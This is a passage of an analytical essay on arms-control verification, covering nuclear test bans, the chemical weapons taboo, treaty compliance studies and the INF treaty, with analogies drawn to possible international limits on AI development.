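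The two sites differ because the upper mantle under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of a P-wave's energy, while Semipalatinsk sits on old, cold rock that lets more of it through. Evernden and Marsh (1987) were among the scientists who attributed the strong Soviet signals to this kind of geological difference. American agencies corrected for it but disagreed about how much to allow, and the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests had probably broken the limit. In the Senate, the treaty was "mired in arguments over Soviet cheating", according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*.

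In 1988 the American and Soviet governments let each other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at the test site, Soviet scientists in Nevada on August 17 and American scientists at Semipalatinsk on September 14. One method of on-site measurement uses a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. With a reliable yield from each site, seismologists could compare the signals recorded far away, and they confirmed that explosions at Semipalatinsk produced stronger P-waves than explosions of the same yield in Nevada.

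The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990, ending what van der Vink and Paine describe as nearly a decade of debate. By then each country had carried out about 300 more underground tests, according to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an analysis by the Berlin think tank SWP. Although the treaty's limit was far above the smallest detectable test, the parties quarreled for years because they couldn't agree on their measurements.

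### A ban on every yield

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 sets no minimum yield, because its negotiators wanted to avoid loopholes. The main nuclear powers understand it to forbid any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. Scientists may still use chemical explosives to shock plutonium without starting such a reaction. The fission in one of these experiments releases about as much energy as 0.1 milligrams of TNT.

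The treaty's worldwide monitoring network uses seismic stations and sensors for underwater sound, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactivity. Its designers aimed to detect explosions of 1 kiloton, and it can now detect explosions of about 500 tons. The CTBTO (2026), the Vienna organization that runs the network, says that this is roughly 3% of the Hiroshima yield and that the network detected all six North Korean tests. The network may do much better at known test sites, where seismologists can compare a new signal with recordings of old explosions. Liang cites a report that suggests a detection limit there of a few tens of tons or less.

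Still, 500 tons is about five trillion times the energy of the legal plutonium experiments, and the treaty forbids many explosions between those sizes that the network could miss. To address this, the negotiators agreed to let inspectors visit a suspicious site at short notice. But inspections can begin only when the treaty enters into force, which requires 44 particular states to ratify it. Nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of China, Russia and the United States. The US Senate voted against the treaty in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Inspectors keep practicing anyway, and about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in an exercise in Namibia in November 2026, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026).

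### Two tremors in western China

According to SWP, US government reports since 2019 have suggested that Russia and China are probably conducting secret nuclear tests. On February 6, 2026, State Department official Thomas DiNanno made the first direct accusation against China, saying it had carried out a nuclear explosive test on June 22, 2020, and had used decoupling to hide such tests.

The public evidence is a tremor of magnitude 2.75 that a station in Kazakhstan recorded. The State Department estimates that it corresponds to about 10 tons of TNT. The Semipalatinsk formula gives about 5 tons, though it wasn't designed for anything so small. SWP calculates that if the explosion was in a cavity that weakened the signal 20 to 40 times, its true yield was 200 to 400 tons.

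According to VCDNP (2026), a Vienna research center, another American official said the signal didn't fit an earthquake or mining, but acknowledged that some countries might not trust US assessments. Nobody has independently confirmed the accusation. Later that month, the head of the CTBTO said in a statement that its network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart, and that nobody could judge their cause from this data alone (CTBTO, 2026). The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a pattern that could come from an explosion, or from an earthquake recorded by only one good station.

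SWP places the event under China's Lop Nur test site and suggests that the second tremor came from the explosion's cavity collapsing. The official coordinates of the two tremors don't fit this well. Deep Cuts, an arms control project, notes that they lie more than 100 kilometers from the site's northern edge. They are also about 60 kilometers apart, although a cavity collapse would be expected where the bomb went off. But such small tremors are hard to locate, so the mismatch is only weak evidence against the accusation.

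China denies it, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) points out that the network detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test. But the network can reliably identify only explosions above 500 tons, so this doesn't rule out a smaller one.

These suspicions have had consequences. In October 2025 President Trump cited Russian and Chinese testing when he ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. It wasn't clear what he meant. He gave the order to the Department of War, although the Department of Energy does the testing (Lewis and Stein, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, 2025). The energy secretary soon said the planned tests would not be nuclear explosions (Exchange Monitor, *Morning Briefing*, 2025). Russia also threatened to resume testing (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states’ refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). As of October 2026, no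 state was openly violating the ban (Arms Control Association, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026).

### Would a 500-ton limit have been better?

If the 1996 treaty had allowed explosions of up to 500 tons, the test that the United States says caused the 2020 tremor would probably have been legal, and Washington would have had no violation to announce. Governments would also have had clear evidence of most explosions above that limit.

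But the nuclear powers could then have tested openly below the limit, and some would have had good reasons to. According to the National Academies study that Liang cites, tests under 100 tons can help a country check a weapon's safety and develop simple low-yield bombs, and tests between 100 tons and 1 kiloton can help it improve its implosion designs and prove that compact weapons work. China would probably have gained most, because it had carried out only 45 tests by 1996, compared with 1,054 by the United States and 715 by the Soviet Union. Analysts would also have argued about yields again, trying to tell 450 tons from 600.

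The complete ban looks like the better choice here, mainly because tests that can't be detected are less useful than tests that can. India, Pakistan and North Korea are the only countries known to have tested nuclear weapons since 1996, and other countries noticed when they did. In 1963, however, the superpowers could develop nearly everything they wanted through underground tests, which were harder to detect, so leaving those tests out of the treaty removed most of its value as a limit on weapons.

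The complete ban needs some way to settle suspicions before they destroy it. The Arms Control Association wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary checks at their old test sites before the treaty enters into force. The Biden administration invited Chinese and Russian observers to Nevada, but both countries declined. The Trump administration is now pushing for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with China (Atwood and Winkie, 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*). Like the 1988 experiments, a visit to a test site would show more than further argument about a faint signal.

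### Did treaties wait for detection?

Governments limited the 1963 treaty to tests they could detect, and the Senate delayed the 1974 limit to wait for better detection. But the effort to reach agreements also produced much of the progress in detection. Before 1960, the US government spent about $0.7 million a year on basic seismology. After the Geneva talks ran into trouble, an expert panel recommended about $18 million a year, and the government spent roughly that much. The money paid for about 125 standard seismic stations around the world, which also helped geologists develop the theory of plate tectonics.

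The same thing happened with later agreements. Ringdal and Marshall (1989) describe considerable research into yield estimation after the 1974 treaty. Governments built most of the present monitoring network after they had signed the complete ban, and it works better than the negotiators expected. The latest US accusation, that China is carrying out decoupled tests, has also encouraged research, though the experiments began earlier. On September 30, 2026, the United States set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of such tests, according to Singh (2026), in *US says it conducted experiment*. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes a series of seven experiments, including one in 2023 that used 16.3 tons of explosives.

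It is unclear whether a complete ban in 1963 would have produced good detection sooner. Richards and Zavales find that the greatest improvements came from monitoring the underground tests that the treaty allowed. With a complete ban, seismologists would have had far fewer explosions to learn from, but they might have had the 170 monitoring posts from the 1958 plan, which nobody ever built. Richards and Zavales estimate that those posts would have made monitoring about ten times as sensitive as Washington wanted in 1963.

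A compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP could probably be policed by satellite, but it would be a bit like the 1963 treaty, because developers could move to training runs below it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's much lower limits would be more like the 1996 ban, since some violations would be invisible and some accusations impossible to settle. The test bans suggest that the lower limit can still be worth having, provided that inspections are available from the first day and the parties check their measuring methods together before making any accusations. However, a weapons designer would learn roughly as much from a secret 400-ton explosion today as in 1996, while a training run too small to detect produces a more capable model every year. A compute limit that covers only detectable training runs would therefore allow increasingly dangerous training over time, unless detection improves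 at least as fast as training methods.

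## Whether prohibitions that nobody can check still restrain states

A worldwide network of instruments monitors compliance with the 1996 nuclear test ban, though it misses small explosions. Other arms treaties have no monitoring, such as the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Its members rely only on each other's promises to comply. If states keep such promises, an AI agreement could also prohibit activities that inspectors cannot verify.

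Governments have dealt with these weapons in three treaties, which differ in what they forbid and in whether anyone checks:

| Treaty | What it forbids | Inspections? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Using chemical or biological weapons in war | No | No gas on Europe's battlefields in the Second World War, but gas in Ethiopia, China and the Iran-Iraq war |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Possessing biological weapons | No | The Soviet Union joined and secretly kept making them |
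| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Possessing or using chemical weapons | Yes | Members destroyed the stockpiles they had declared, but Syria used gas after joining |

The two treaties without inspections had very different results, probably because a gas attack is easier to notice than a secret laboratory. Gas attacks leave victims and witnesses, while a country that makes biological weapons can pass the work off as medical research. In the earlier payoff table, cheating was worth 4 − 3p, where p is the chance that the other side finds out in time to respond. For a gas attack on a major power, p is close to 1, so cheating is worth about 1, well below the 3 each side gets from restraint. For a hidden laboratory, p may be close to 0, which would make cheating worth almost 4, more than restraint.

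It's hard to say how much inspections under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention achieved. Inspectors can watch a country destroy the weapons it has declared, but they can't be sure that it declared everything. The convention also dates from just after the Cold War, when the superpowers had less reason to keep chemical weapons, so some of the destruction might have happened anyway.

### A ban that nobody took seriously

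In 1899, delegates to a peace conference at The Hague banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas. Nobody had developed such a shell yet, and the delegates accepted the ban largely because they expected it to have little effect, according to the political scientists Price and Tannenwald in *Norms and Deterrence*. In the First World War, Germany released chlorine from cylinders in the trenches, and argued that gas was no crueler than blowing soldiers to pieces with artillery.

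Poison gas came up again at the Washington conference of 1921–22, which also limited battleships. A subcommittee of experts unanimously advised the delegates to treat gas like any other weapon and forbid only its use against cities and other large groups of civilians. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on first use instead. The delegates accepted it because they thought it just repeated the old rule. The ban never came into force, but it became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

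Chemical companies had accidentally helped bring about the ban on gas. In the United States and Britain, their lobbyists exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs, and supporters of the armies' gas departments did the same to keep those departments from being closed. They frightened people so much that governments tried again to outlaw the weapon.

States broke the 1899 Hague ban on gas shells within two decades, but it still helped to produce the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which held in Europe during the Second World War. This is some encouragement for vague promises like the one in Shenzhen, although that promise, unlike the 1899 ban, was not written down.

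### Why Britain and Germany didn't use gas

Between the world wars, governments singled out submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of non-military targets, and poison gas as inhumane. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, compares what happened to the limits on each. Britain and Germany both began the war wanting to respect all of them. The limits on submarine attacks collapsed soon after the fighting started, and those on bombing collapsed later. The limit on gas survived, even though both countries had expected and prepared for a gas war.

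Each side in World War II seems to have feared the other's gas. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's book on Allied policy, reports that Western strategists kept gas in mind throughout but meant to use it only if the enemy did so first, and that the Axis powers knew the Allies had it. Legro's *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (2000) says that fear of retaliation also had a significant influence on the German armed forces.

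Gas may also have been the wrong weapon for the war Germany wanted to fight. German generals relied on fast armored advances, and gas would have clogged their supply lines and left them with casualties who needed intensive care. Germany was also short of raw materials, and many of its newest agents weren't ready to use when the war began. Still, the general in charge of German chemical warfare thought that an attacker who achieved surprise with gas would have the advantage even over a well-prepared defender. In 1944, British planners considered using gas to break through if the Allied offensive stalled in Italy or France.

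Legro's explanation is organizational culture, meaning an armed service's beliefs about the right way to fight. British army officers disliked gas because it brought civilian chemists into their business and gave special privileges to the companies that handled it. The army put its artillery branch in charge of chemical warfare, and the artillerymen seemed to care more about their horses than about technical equipment. The Royal Air Force had a better use for gas than the army did, but didn't want it to take up bomber space that could hold explosives. It had spent twenty years promoting bombing aimed at the enemy's industry and morale, and it lobbied hard for permission to carry it out.

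Price and Tannenwald emphasize a taboo, a prohibition so strong that people consider breaking it disgraceful whatever the advantage. They accept that fear of retaliation also helped restrain states. But they argue that statesmen dreaded retaliation with gas more than with firebombs, which also killed people horribly, because decades of public condemnation had set gas apart. They add that the armies were badly prepared for gas partly because of legal and moral opposition to it, so one can't treat the lack of preparation as a separate cause.

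### Cases that separate the explanations

The contrast between bombing and gas is good evidence for Legro's theory. Both invited retaliation in kind and governments had condemned both, so if only fear and condemnation mattered, we would expect similar results. But the armed services felt differently about bombing than they did about gas.

Britain's reactions to accidents support the same conclusion. When German planes bombed London by accident, Britain used the attack for propaganda and as a reason to strike back. In December 1943, in the Italian port of Bari, German bombers hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs in case a gas war broke out. The gas spread through the harbor and the town, and the raid killed some 1,000 civilians, as well as soldiers. The Allies censored the medical reports instead of blaming Germany, and when the secret began to leak, they prepared a statement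 repeating that they would never use gas first.

British commanders also ignored other countries' use of gas. By 1942 they had little doubt that Japan was using it in China, but the army feared that a British response would bring gas attacks on India. In 1944 India was no longer in danger, but the chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence. Legro attributes this to their dislike of gas. They may also have worried about how Germany would react, so this case is less clear than the one at Bari.

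Fear of retaliation better explains where gas was used. Italy used it against Ethiopia and Japan used it against China, and neither victim could retaliate on a similar scale. Iraq has used gas the most since the First World War, especially during its war with Iran in the 1980s, according to ACOUP's *Why Don’t We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020), an essay on a historian's blog. Price and Tannenwald attribute the lapses in Ethiopia and Iran to an old idea that the rule protected only "civilized" nations. Italy said that Ethiopia was not one of them. In 1988 Iraq's foreign minister defended his country's use of gas by telling Europeans, "You are living on a civilized continent." A taboo that fails when the victim is weak is hard to distinguish from fear of retaliation, though this may be how the users justified themselves.

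The best evidence for a taboo comes from wars in which one side could have used gas without facing gas attacks in return. Price and Tannenwald list the Spanish Civil War, the Korean War, the French wars in Indochina and Algeria, the Vietnam War and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. Vietnam belongs on the list only if tear gas and defoliants don't count as chemical weapons. ACOUP excludes both from its definition, but a definition that included them would make the record of restraint look worse.

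The American war against Japan is probably the hardest test. By 1944 Japanese soldiers were fighting from caves and tunnels on Pacific islands, where Price and Tannenwald think gas would have been enormously effective. They see no threat of retaliation that would have deterred the Americans. Neither country had ratified the Geneva Protocol. The Americans still didn't use gas, although they burned soldiers alive in the same caves with flamethrowers. But the army's chief of staff, General George Marshall, proposed using it in 1945. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, takes this as evidence that a taboo can stop restraining people when it conflicts with another moral rule. A commander's duty to keep his own soldiers alive could be such a rule. Japan surrendered that August, so nobody knows whether the Americans would have used gas in an invasion.

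Nuclear weapons pose a similar puzzle. The United States didn't use them in Korea, though it had a near monopoly on them for ten years. As Tannenwald points out in *The Nuclear Taboo*, fear of retaliation also doesn't explain why Britain didn't use them in the Falklands War.

No single explanation fits all these cases. Fear of retaliation explains most of where gas was and wasn't used, but not the Pacific or Korea. Military culture explains why bombing escalated and gas didn't. The taboo probably mattered most where using gas would have been safe and useful, which is also where it came closest to failing.

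### What happens after a visible violation

Even governments that break the gas ban usually pretend to respect it. Iraq admitted using gas only in the last year of its war with Iran, and even then said it supported the general rule. After the large gas attack in Syria in 2013, both sides in the civil war denied responsibility. Price (2013) argued at the time that the attack was strengthening the taboo, because of those denials and the widespread outcry. Syria's later use of gas makes this look too optimistic. Denials are good evidence that a government fears exposure, but not that this fear will keep it from using gas.

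A prohibition's effect also depends on whether other countries choose to react to violations. An article in American Legion (2013) contrasts President Obama, who treated the Syrian attack as an outrage, with the Reagan administration, which played down Iraq's use of gas in the 1980s. Verification would have made little difference in Iraq's case, since powerful countries may choose to ignore violations by a state that is useful to them.

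### How gas compares with the other rules of war

*Compliance with the Laws of War* (Morrow and Jo, 2006) introduced a dataset that covers nine issues in twentieth-century wars between states, including the treatment of prisoners, the protection of civilians and the use of chemical and biological weapons. Each entry describes how one country behaved toward one enemy on one issue.

In Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, a draft of a book, the entries are scored by how serious the violations were and how often they happened. Morrow had evidence for 947 of them:

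| Level of compliance | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Full, with no reported violations | 41% |
| High, with minor or infrequent violations | 32% |
| Low, with frequent major violations | 21% |
| None to speak of | 6% |

In Morrow's study, states obeyed the rules on chemical and biological weapons best and the rules on civilians worst. The gap was about one full level on the compliance scale, larger than the effect of anything else he studied. He thinks this is because of who can break each rule. Any soldier with a rifle can shoot a civilian, whatever the orders, but soldiers can use gas only if their commanders issue it. When individuals can break a rule on their own, the enemy can't tell whether the government is trying to obey it, and retaliation can spiral.

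Morrow's compliance score for chemical and biological weapons is somewhat inflated. If the specialist literature doesn't mention that a country used them in a given war, he counts it as fully compliant, even if it didn't own any. He reasons that any country could have developed them. That may be true, but his method gives armies that never had gas the same score as armies that had it and chose not to use it.

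Morrow also found that enemies tend to behave alike. In more than 90% of the cases he compared, the two sides were no more than one level apart. They matched each other more closely when both had ratified the relevant treaty, and their responses to violations were 28% to 162% stronger than in other cases. His earlier article, *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), reports that democracies that ratify a treaty are more likely to obey it, while ratification makes no difference to how other countries behave.

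This would mean that China's ratification of an AI treaty shouldn't by itself reassure the United States much. But if both countries ratified it, each would probably be quicker to retaliate for the other's violations, which gives both a reason to comply. This assumes that a pattern from wartime also holds in peacetime, when violations are harder to see and governments have more to lose by retaliating.

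### Do states promise only what is easy?

High compliance may just mean that states agreed to very little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, illustrate this with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether orchestras need rehearsals. She goes to fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and fifteen in another that hasn't. The orchestras make equally few mistakes. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music.

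Downs and colleagues were responding to scholars who had found that states usually comply with treaties even though nobody punishes violations. They suggest asking how "deep" a treaty is, meaning how much it changes what states would have done without it. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. If a treaty cuts the tariffs by 5%, a country gains so little by cheating that threatening to suspend the treaty for two periods is enough to deter it. As the cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. At about 37%, even a threat to end the treaty forever is barely enough.

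This is a serious objection to using the gas ban as evidence of restraint, because British generals who didn't want to use gas gave up little by promising not to. But it doesn't explain the whole record, since Marshall clearly saw a use for gas in 1945 and the British planners of 1944 thought it might have some value. The ban was a minor restriction for much of the British army and a greater one for commanders who faced a stalemate.

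The 1995 ban on blinding lasers seems to require little sacrifice from almost any state. A soldier who can aim a laser at someone's eyes can usually aim a rifle at them, so even perfect compliance would be weak evidence that the ban restrains anybody. The Mine Ban Convention is a better test because it requires members to give up a cheap weapon that helps slow an invading army, which a government that fears invasion might want. In 2025, members began to withdraw. Withdrawal is at least public, so neighbors know that the country may be laying mines, whereas a country that cheats in secret still benefits from their trust.

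*Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control agreements and found no significant link between how much verification a treaty requires and how many signatories fail to ratify it. If anything, treaties with more verification did slightly better. So leaving inspections out probably doesn't make ratification much easier once governments have signed. But the data can't include agreements that were never signed, such as the inspection protocol for biological weapons that the United States rejected in 2001.

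### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Researchers have tried hardest to separate the effect of a promise from the effect of a state's existing intentions when studying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. Few of its members have ever tried to build a bomb, but many never wanted one. According to *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, six of 13 statistical studies found that the treaty was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

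In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to get around the problem by estimating how likely each country was to join the treaty, then comparing members with non-members that looked very similar in a given year. They put the chance of pursuing a bomb in any one year at 6.65% for a non-member and 1.14% for a member. Over ten years at those rates, a non-member would have about a 50% chance of starting a weapons program and a member about an 11% chance.

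The comparison is reliable only if the countries were well matched. A government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to look like one that doesn't, so the researchers may have paired countries with different intentions. CSIS notes that such an error would have to be quite large to reverse the result, but doubts that anyone can fully separate the treaty's effect from countries' reasons for joining it.

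The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires its members to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. No country has made nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*. This record is evidence that a checked ban can work, so it doesn't support the case for unchecked AI rules.

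### Which AI rules resemble the gas ban?

Unchecked rules have held best when a violation was obvious, the weapon was something armies could do without, and the victim could retaliate. Morrow's results suggest that it also helps if governments control who can break the rule. AI rules meet these conditions to very different degrees:

| What states would forbid | Would others notice a violation? | What could a violator gain? | Could a rival retaliate in kind? |
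|---|---|---|---|
| Letting AI launch nuclear weapons | Probably not before a launch | Usually little | Yes, but at great risk to itself |
| Cyberattacks on hospitals and power grids | They would see the damage but maybe not the attacker | Little in peacetime, more in a war | Yes, if it knows who did it |
| Weapons that choose human targets by themselves | Rarely | Speed, and fewer soldiers at risk | Yes |
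| Mass surveillance of a country's own citizens | Sometimes, through leaks | A lot, for a government that fears its people | No |
| Building a model that can take down a power grid | No | Possibly a large military advantage | Only if it finds out |

The rule against letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons is the most likely to hold without inspections, even though nobody could see a violation, because governments have their own reasons not to hand over that decision. By the standard of Downs and colleagues, this is a shallow promise, since most governments would behave the same way without it. A country might be an exception if it fears an enemy could kill its leaders before they can order a launch. It would have more reason to automate the decision, so its promise would be less reliable.

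Cyberattacks on hospitals and power grids are more like gas attacks, because their effects, such as a blackout, are hard to miss. A victim can't easily see whether an AI model helped write the attack code, so the rule should forbid the attack itself, however the attacker prepared it. It would still be difficult to know whom to blame, because criminals who obtain a copy of a capable model can break the rule without a government's permission, and a government can blame criminals for its own attacks. In this respect, cyberattacks are much closer to Morrow's soldiers with rifles than to an army that keeps its gas under guard.

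Uncertainty about the culprit also makes retaliation dangerous. In 1942, Churchill promised Stalin that Britain would use gas on Germany if Germany used it on the Soviet Union. The promise horrified the British chiefs of staff, who thought it might start a gas war immediately. Many of them objected that they could not check whether a Soviet claim was true. A government that promises to retaliate for cyberattacks on its allies could face the same problem, with less time to decide.

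A drone strike looks much the same from the ground whether an officer approved the target or software chose it, so an enemy can see the damage without knowing whether the strike broke a rule against autonomous weapons. An enemy that suspects a violation would probably respond by removing its own officers from the decision, and then neither side would be keeping the rule. Commanders control these weapons, so a government that wants to obey the rule can do so. But compliance would depend far more on each country's own military lawyers and courts than on fear of the enemy.

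A ban on domestic surveillance is a poor candidate for a prohibition that nobody can check, because a foreign government can't usefully respond to a violation by spying on its own citizens. Human rights treaties have a discouraging record. According to a Nautilus interview about a review of treaties' effects, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child is associated with worse human rights practices and more child labor. This doesn't prove that the treaty caused either, but it doesn't suggest that the treaty worked. The same review found that treaties seem to have more impact when fewer than about five countries negotiate them, which slightly favors starting with the United States and China.

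The closest evidence so far on whether unchecked AI promises are kept comes from companies. Andersson Sundén and colleagues cite an assessment of AI companies' voluntary commitments to the White House, which found an average compliance of 53%. Those companies had no rival that would punish them for breaking their word, and many of the commitments were burdensome to keep.

A ban on possessing a dangerous model would have much the same weakness as the Biological Weapons Convention. A state could secretly build the model and improve it for years, and its rivals might learn of it only after an attack, when it would be too late to respond by building their own. Until inspectors can examine models, a promise not to attack each other's power grids would probably protect two rival governments more than a promise not to own a model capable of such an attack.

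## Whether a complete ban is easier to check than a ceiling

A category ban, which forbids a whole class of things, is easier to check than a ceiling, which permits them up to a numerical limit. The naval treaties set ceilings, so a spy who saw a new Japanese cruiser could not prove a violation until somebody worked out its weight. If the treaties had banned cruisers, the sighting alone would have proved a violation.

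### Ten hidden missiles

Under a complete ban, one confirmed sighting proves a violation. Suppose a country hides ten banned missiles, and its rival has an independent 5% chance of seeing each one. The chance of missing all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the rival has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one.

If the treaty instead lets each side keep 100 missiles and the country has 110, the rival will probably see five or six, about what it would see if there were only 100. To prove a violation by counting, it has to find 101 different missiles. Even with a 90% chance of seeing each one, it would find that many only about a third of the time, which is slightly worse than poor surveillance does under the ban.

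Negotiators can narrow this gap by requiring all legal missiles to stay in declared places. Any missile seen elsewhere is then a violation, so the ceiling works like a ban outside those places. Inspectors still have to count the missiles inside them.

A ban also removes legal activities that could hide illegal ones. A country with 100 legal missiles needs a factory, test flights and trained crews, all of which can also support ten illegal missiles. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, made this argument in a 1987 speech included in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). He conceded that the Soviet Union might hide some missiles after a ban. But he thought the United States would notice if the Soviets tested them, trained troops to use them or maintained bases for them, and that the missiles would have little military value otherwise.

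### From 100 warheads to zero

Nitze was defending the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which began as a proposed ban, became a ceiling during the negotiations and ended as a ban. In 1977 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach Western Europe and most of Asia. NATO responded in 1979 with a plan to put 572 American missiles in Europe while negotiating. In 1981 President Reagan proposed that neither side have any such missiles. The Soviet Union refused because it already had hundreds and the United States had none in place.

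The two sides then bargained over numbers. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (1988), the Soviets wanted a limit of 300 missiles and aircraft on each side, with British and French forces counting toward the Western total. The Americans suggested equal limits between 50 and 450 warheads, and later 420. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed on 100 warheads each, with none in Europe. The Soviets would keep theirs in Asia and the Americans would keep theirs in the United States. Their negotiators kept arguing over whether the American warheads could be placed in Alaska, where they would be within range of Soviet territory.

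The Americans wanted intrusive inspections to enforce this ceiling. Under their plan of March 1987, inspectors could demand to visit a suspect site on short notice and the other side couldn't refuse, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*. In April the Americans told the Soviets that checking would be simpler if both sides gave up the last 100 warheads too. Japan and China, which were within range of the SS-20, also pressed Moscow to accept zero. Edward Rowny, another American negotiator, recalls in a memoir from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers that the two countries tactfully stressed how much easier zero would be to verify, rather than their own safety.

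Gorbachev accepted in July 1987, in an interview with an Indonesian newspaper. The treaty he and Reagan signed that December bans all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The rules had changed considerably since March:

| | Plan for 100 warheads each | Treaty with none |
|---|---|---|
| Making the missiles | Allowed | Banned |
| Test flights | Allowed | Banned |
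| Suspect sites | Inspection on demand | No right to inspect |
| Declared sites | Short-notice inspection | Short-notice inspection, including sites that had closed |
| Missile factories | Permanent monitoring | Permanent monitoring of one plant in each country |

### Did zero make the inspections lighter?

The White House said it no longer needed to inspect suspect sites because there would be no factories or launch sites left to find. According to a 1987 report in Time, another reason was that the FBI, the CIA and some allies had realized that Soviet inspectors would get the same rights in the West. The idea of Soviet inspectors in an American missile plant "drove our people up the wall", a Pentagon official told the magazine. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Hails ‘Breakthrough’ on Euromissiles* reported that the administration had been willing to soften the inspection rule even before Gorbachev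 accepted a complete ban.

Fear of Soviet inspectors probably gave Washington the motive to drop inspections of suspect sites, and the ban made them easier to give up. The best evidence that the total ban mattered comes from the negotiations over long-range missiles, where American officials had the same secrets to protect. Nitze said that treaty would need inspections of suspect sites because it would limit the weapons instead of banning them. Secretary of State George Shultz also thought a total ban was easier to police than a numerical limit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Verification--With Strategic Arms, Job Gets Tougher*. The planned limit was 6,000 warheads for each side. John Rhinelander, a lawyer who had worked on an earlier arms treaty, warned that making sure neither side had 6,001 would require almost impossibly cumbersome procedures. He preferred the older practice of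 tacitly accepting that small violations don't matter.

Once both sides had agreed to stop production, the Americans thought they no longer needed monitors at the plants. Then in October the Soviets disclosed that the first stage of the SS-25, a legal long-range missile, looked much like that of the banned SS-20. This brought back factory monitoring, and the two sides agreed to station 30 American inspectors at the plant in Votkinsk that assembled the SS-25. The inspectors could image the inside of every missile container that left the plant and open eight containers a year. The Soviets also agreed to open the garage roofs at SS-25 bases up to six times a year so that American satellites could check what was inside.

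By the end of May 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union had eliminated all their declared missiles, and each had used its full quota of 60 short-notice inspections, according to the Federation of American Scientists. They eliminated 2,692 missiles in total. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* lists 846 as American and 1,846 as Soviet.

Nobody in Washington had been sure how many SS-20s existed. Press clippings in the same CIA file as Nitze's speech report that the Soviets declared 650, while the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated 1,000 to 1,200. The CIA and the State Department had previously estimated 550 to 600. Under a ceiling, inspectors would have needed the true number to know whether the Soviets were complying. The Soviets could still have hidden missiles under the ban, but any SS-20 found after the deadline was illegal, whichever estimate was right.

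### A range of 480 kilometers

A category ban still needs a boundary, and this ban's boundary was a number. In a January 1988 article in the CIA file, a critic asked how the West would notice if the Soviets extended the range of a legal 300-kilometer missile but never tested it at full range.

Negotiators could handle existing missiles by naming them. The Soviet military put the range of its new SS-23 at about 400 kilometers, which would have made it legal, but Gorbachev agreed to include it. The treaty lists it among the missiles to be destroyed, so inspectors never had to decide how far it could fly. Negotiators couldn't do this for missiles that nobody had designed yet.

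In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range, and later identified it as the 9M729. Russia said the missile could fly only 480 kilometers, 20 less than the shortest banned range. American officials said Russia had first tested it well beyond 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles not meant for use on land. They said Russia then tested the same missile over a shorter distance from a mobile launcher, so either test could look legal by itself.

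Russia eventually admitted that the missile existed and showed its launcher and container to foreign military attachés and journalists, but this didn't establish how far the missile could fly. The treaty's inspection rights had ended in 2001. Russia also made accusations against the United States, including that American missile-defense launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The United States withdrew, and the treaty expired on August 2, 2019, according to the National Security Archive (2019).

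Under a complete ban, one sighting proves a violation only if people can recognize the forbidden thing. They could recognize the SS-20, except that it resembled the SS-25. For the 9M729, they also had to know the missile's range, which the United States and Russia disagreed about for five years.

### Why rivals can agree on none

A limit of zero also has an advantage in bargaining. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that rivals who can't easily negotiate tend to settle on a focal point, an outcome that stands out so clearly that each expects the other to choose it. His example in *Arms and Influence* (1966) was poison gas. A ban on all gas needs little explanation, whereas a rule that allows some has to specify how much, where and against whom. Under a complete ban, a government that uses a little gas also can't claim it thought the limit was higher.

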